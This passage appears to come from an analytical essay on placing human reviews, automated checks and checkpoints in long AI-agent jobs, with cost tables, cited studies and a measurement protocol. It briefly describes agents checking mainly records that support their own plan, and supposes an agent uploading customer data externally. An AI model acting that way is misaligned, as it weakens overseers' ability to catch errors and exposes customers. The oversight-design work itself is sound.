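| Before the irreversible action | 60 minutes just before the release | 3% | $195 |
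| At the end | 60 minutes just after the release | 33% | $937 |

(The losses leave out the $100 for the reviewer.)

The review before the release works best because every error it could catch has already occurred. With evenly spaced reviews, the reviewer has used 48 of the 60 minutes before an error at step 170 occurs. Earlier reviews reduce rework, but at $1 per step this saves less than $30 per job.

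The figure for checking every step is optimistic, because nobody can review a whole job in 18 seconds. If the reviewer judged only the latest action and caught 13.6% of errors, the same share of dangerous commands that the testers caught in permission prompts, about 29% of releases would be faulty.

In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of check placement using 500 coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified. At each step chosen for a check, the model MiniMax-M2.7 proposed five actions and scored them to pick one.

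| Steps checked | Share of steps | Tasks solved | Cost relative to no checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| All | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |
| Every fifth | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| Exploring the code | 41% | 76.0% | 1.68 |
| Fixing | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 |
| Validating the fix | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97 |
| Closeout | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |

Checks during closeout, when the agent finishes its work, did best and cost least, which agrees with the calculation. Evenly spaced checks did slightly worse than none. But each placement had only one run per task, and the differences are no larger than the 1.4-point spread among the three runs without checks. Zou and colleagues would need about 24,000 independent runs per placement to reliably detect a gain of 1.1 points, or fewer if they compared results on the same tasks. The evidence on cost is firmer. Checking every step more than doubled the bill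 for little or no gain.

The study's own method uses a small trained model to decide when to compare alternatives. It compared them at about 3.4% of steps and raised the success rate from 75.5% to 77.2%, at 9% extra cost. A second agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, improved by a similar amount. The largest effect in the study was a drop in the success rate, to about 70%, when the agent knew that a verifier would choose among its proposals and had to offer varied ones.

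A check before the release also can't undo earlier harm. *PolicyGuide* (2026) points out that when agents have to follow a company's procedures, checks that run only before state-changing actions miss an agent that skips required evidence or gives a customer wrong instructions, even if the final change is permissible. The paper proves that an ideal checker keeps a run within the rules only if a check takes place wherever the first departure could occur. In the invoice job, an agent that uploaded customer data to an outside service at step 60 would have done the damage long before the review. The developer should therefore look for every irreversible action, including disclosures, not just the release.

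### Which assumptions change the ranking

The next table shows how losses, rounded to the nearest $10, change with different inputs. The second column keeps half of the errors in the plan and raises the cost of redoing a step. Each of the other columns changes one input from the original example.

| Placement | Half of errors in the plan | Same, with $15 to redo a step | High dependence | Reviewer tires | $50,000 release |
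|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | $450 | $640 | $1,150 | $1,280 | $6,420 |
| Even spacing | $370 | $600 | $1,080 | $520 | $5,090 |
| After the plan | $910 | $930 | $1,580 | $1,500 | $15,010 |
| Before the release | $210 | $790 | $920 | $190 | $1,680 |
| At the end | $950 | $1,530 | $1,290 | $940 | $9,100 |

Early errors, like those in many of the 95 failed runs, make a plan review much more useful, but not enough to make it the better choice, because a late review still catches most of them and redoing the work is cheap. If redoing a step costs more than about $8, even spacing becomes the best of the five options. A step could easily cost that much to redo when it is a long experiment or when a deadline is close.

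High dependence doesn't change the ranking of the reviews, because in this calculation it affects every review equally. But it cuts the value of the review before the release by more than half, from $1,355 to about $630.

In practice, dependence may vary with where the check is placed, since a wrong file is easier to notice in a plan than in a tidy edit. Suppose half of the errors arise in the plan, and the reviewer's misses are independent except for plan errors seen just before the release, where dependence is high. Spending an hour on review just before the release then leaves 11% of releases faulty. Splitting that hour equally between reviewing the plan and reviewing just before the release leaves 9% faulty and saves rework. *AgentClick* (2026) describes a tool for this kind of plan review, in which the user edits a long plan before the expensive work starts. The paper shows that such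 edits are possible but doesn't measure how many errors they remove.

For the tiring reviewer, the table uses the fatigue curve from *Oversight Has a Capacity*. The reviewer is fully reliable for 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points with each further review, down to 20%. Checking every step then leaves about 25% of releases faulty, twice as many as before, and does worse than a review after the release. The reviewer is freshest during the plan, when few errors exist yet. In the paper's simulation of this reviewer, the best policy sent 64% of actions for review and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending everything let 57% through. The curve is an assumption about how people tire, so the exact optimum means little, but the measured drop in attention over a session of permission prompts also suggests that reviewers become less reliable as they review more.

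Raising the cost of a faulty release doesn't change the order, but it justifies more review. If each hour of review misses errors independently, a third hour before the release would lose money when a faulty release costs $5,000 but gain about $50 when it costs $50,000.

### Reviewing every job or none

A company might give an agent a hundred jobs like this a month and have someone review half of them. Factory engineers studied a similar question in the 1960s when deciding what share of items to inspect after each stage of production. Lindsay and Bishop (1964), in *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, showed that the total cost of inspection and scrap is lowest when each stage has either every item inspected or none. *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans* (1966) reached the same conclusion for batches, under certain conditions.

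At a single stage, if every inspection costs the same and prevents the same expected loss, each one changes the total cost by the same amount, so if the first is worthwhile, so is the last. For the hour before the release, the break-even point is a loss of about $440 per faulty release. The company should review all hundred jobs if the loss is higher than that, and none if it is lower.

Partial review can still make sense when those conditions fail. If the company can tell risky jobs from safe ones, it should review all the risky ones. Partial review can also make sense when the reviewer tires, because the fiftieth review is less effective than the first. And a company that would otherwise review nothing still needs to check a small random sample to learn whether the error rate has changed.

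Eppen and Hurst (1974) studied imperfect inspectors in *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process*. They found that the best policy usually, though not always, has one region in which to inspect and one in which not to. A single cut-off for risk is therefore a reasonable starting point, but the developer should compare it with alternatives.

### When an agent should ask

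Asking the user a question can prevent an error that a reviewer would otherwise have to find. The agent fixing the invoices could ask at the start which file computes prices, or it could look for the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this choice for several agents that can ask the same person.

Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed, because the answer may not be in the records. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the records contain the answer, and that each search finds it half the time if they do. The first search then has a 25% chance of success, the second has 17% after one failure, and the third has 10% after two. After enough failures, asking for the answer is more efficient than searching again.

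An agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, because the person can answer while the agent keeps working. If it waits until it is stuck, the agent sits idle and the task stalls. Wang and colleagues show that no priority score calculated separately for each agent is always optimal, because each question also delays other agents' questions. Their policy estimates how much the two tasks in each pair would delay each other. On 864 simulated cases, its cost was 18–31% lower on average than that of three common rules for when to ask, and within 0.07% of the optimum. They assume that every answer is correct, so their model applies better to requests for missing information than to review, where the person may miss the error.

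An agent left to choose its own checks may also miss the ones that matter. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) builds on a finding that agents with a limited number of checks mostly inspected records that supported their current plan. They were much less likely to check a record when it stated a constraint that mattered to the decision. An agent that assumes the shop uses the abandoned price file would probably check only its edit, not that assumption. The harness should therefore schedule at least some of the checks.

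### How far apart to put checkpoints

Automatic tests cost far less than an hour of a person's time, so a developer can run them during the job and save a checkpoint whenever they pass. Young's *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974) approximates how often to save checkpoints for programs that crash.

Let C be the cost of a checkpoint and M the mean distance between errors, both measured in steps. With a checkpoint every T steps, saving costs C/T per step. An error occurs about once in M steps and on average destroys half an interval, so repeated work costs T/(2M) per step. The sum is smallest when the two costs are equal, which gives Young's rule:

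T = √(2CM)

With C = 2 and M = 100, the best interval is √400 = 20 steps. Saving and repeated work then each add 10% to the length of the job. Young's example was a computer that failed every 14.72 hours and took 15 seconds to save, which gave an interval of 21 minutes.

Young assumed that someone notices a failure as soon as it happens. That is true of a crash, but not of an edit to the wrong file. If only the check at the end of the interval reveals the error, the agent loses the whole interval instead of half. Repeated work then costs T/M per step, and the best interval is shorter:

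T = √(CM)

With the same values, this is √200, or about 14 steps. C now has to cover the check as well as the save.

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact version of the formula, which allows for further errors when the agent repeats the work. With this version, the best interval is about 13 steps. The agent then does the equivalent of 1.315 steps for each step of progress, compared with 1.345 at an interval of 20, so using the wrong formula adds only about 2% to the work.

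This tolerance is typical. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) applied Young's rule to training a language model on 504 graphics processors. At 1.4 times the best interval, the overhead from saving and lost work was 1.82%, compared with a minimum of 1.72%. An evaluator who knows M only roughly can therefore still choose a good interval.

Using the right M matters more. An agent that makes errors at 1% of steps has an M of 100 only if it corrects none of them. In the invoice job it corrects 80%, so errors that need a check occur once in 500 steps, and the best interval is about 31 steps. Evenly spaced tests are compatible with a single human review before the release, because the tests limit how much work the agent has to repeat and the review protects the $5,000.

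Zhao and colleagues tested their formula with GPT-6 Astra on 16-step chains of arithmetic, where the model got about 5% of steps wrong. They forecast that, given the overhead they measured, checking every four steps would require the least total work, equivalent to 25.2 model calls per chain. The results matched both forecasts. But the check was a program that always correctly identified whether a segment was right, and few coding tasks have such a check.

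A harness may save a bad state if it uses a less reliable check or none at all. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013) studied this danger in supercomputers in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*. If a machine keeps only its last three checkpoints and detects an error late, all three may contain the error. In one of their examples, the chance of this during a ten-day job was about 1 in 2,600. When each save took a tenth of the time, the best interval between saves fell from about 100 minutes to less than 35. The last good checkpoint was then discarded sooner, which raised the risk to 1 in 2.

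Their remedy is to check immediately before saving a state that the system will trust. Aupy and colleagues run several checks per save when checks are much faster than saves, and several saves per check when saves are much faster. A coding agent can usually save a few files quickly, while a thorough check is slow, so the harness can save often, check less often, and search backwards through the saves when a check fails. It should also keep the original state for the whole run, since many agent errors begin in the plan and become visible much later.

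Young's rule also assumes that restarting from a checkpoint saves all the time spent on the work before it. *RippleCP* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) tested this on 12 tasks from SWE-bench Verified by restarting a coding agent from different points after the same failure.

| Checkpoint | Work it protected | Time it saved |
|---|---|---|
| The first, compared with starting again | 156.5 seconds | 100.0 seconds |
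| One more, a step later | 41.8 seconds | −1.1 seconds |

The agent solves the problem again rather than replaying its lost steps, and this time it may take a shorter route. The second checkpoint saved no measurable time (95% confidence interval: −9.5 to 8.4 seconds). However, these runs had only three or four large steps, and about three quarters of the work was in the first. A 200-step job probably has more than one point worth saving at, but the developer would have to take measurements to find them.

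A harness can also decide during the task when to save. After every step, *Belayer* (2026), a system for training agents, compares the expected time lost to redoing unsaved work with the delay that saving would cause. It saves while the model is writing its next response, which avoids part of that delay. This works for crashes, but a silent error also needs a check, which may not finish before the response does.

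### A measurement protocol

An evaluator can replace the assumptions with measurements in six stages. The sample sizes here are for the invoice job.

1. **Log first errors.** Run the agent about 300 times and have two people label every error, noting the step, the phase and whether the agent corrected it. About 100 runs should contain an uncorrected error. If the first one is in the plan in 50 of them, the 95% confidence interval for that share is 40–60%.

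2. **Plant errors.** Put known faults into otherwise sound work, without telling the reviewer which runs contain them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends doing this in the ordinary stream of approvals and tracking the detection rate along with the reviewer's workload. If the load exceeds a set limit, the system has to slow the agents down or add reviewers. The share of faulty runs that the reviewer sees should stay close to the real one, about a third here, since a reviewer who expects a fault in nearly every run will look harder. A reviewer who misses 10 of 100 planted faults has a true miss rate between about 5% and 18%.

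3. **Count joint misses.** Give the same reviewer runs with the agent's own errors, and use the labels from the first stage to count the misses. If the reviewer misses 55 of 100, compared with 10% of planted faults, the interval for the degree of dependence is roughly 39–61%. With two checkers, count the errors that both miss instead of multiplying their separate miss rates. The people who label the errors need more time and information than the reviewer, or they will overlook the same ones.

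4. **Record recoveries in successful runs.** The 300 runs should contain about 600 errors, of which the agent corrects 480. An evaluator who looked only at the failed runs would find a recovery rate of about 57% instead of 80%.

5. **Test the chosen placement on new runs.** A placement that looks best on the first 300 runs may owe part of its lead to luck. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, select the cheapest review policy that reaches a target on one set of cases, then freeze it and test it on another. They applied this to audits of patient records, where an agent gives a verdict and a confidence level, and the policy decides which verdicts a clinician reviews. Two agents were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, the first needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the second only 29.6%. An evaluator who compared only accuracy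 would have chosen the agent that needs more review. For the invoice job, about 210 new runs per placement would give an 80% chance of telling 3% faulty releases from 10%.

6. **Report intervals and what they change.** Errors in the same run are related, so the evaluator should resample whole runs, not single steps, when calculating intervals. Then repeat the placement calculation with the low and high end of each input. With half of the errors in the plan, a cost of $5 for redoing a step favours one review before the release, and a cost of $15 favours even spacing. If the estimate covers both, the evaluator should measure that cost more precisely before recommending either.
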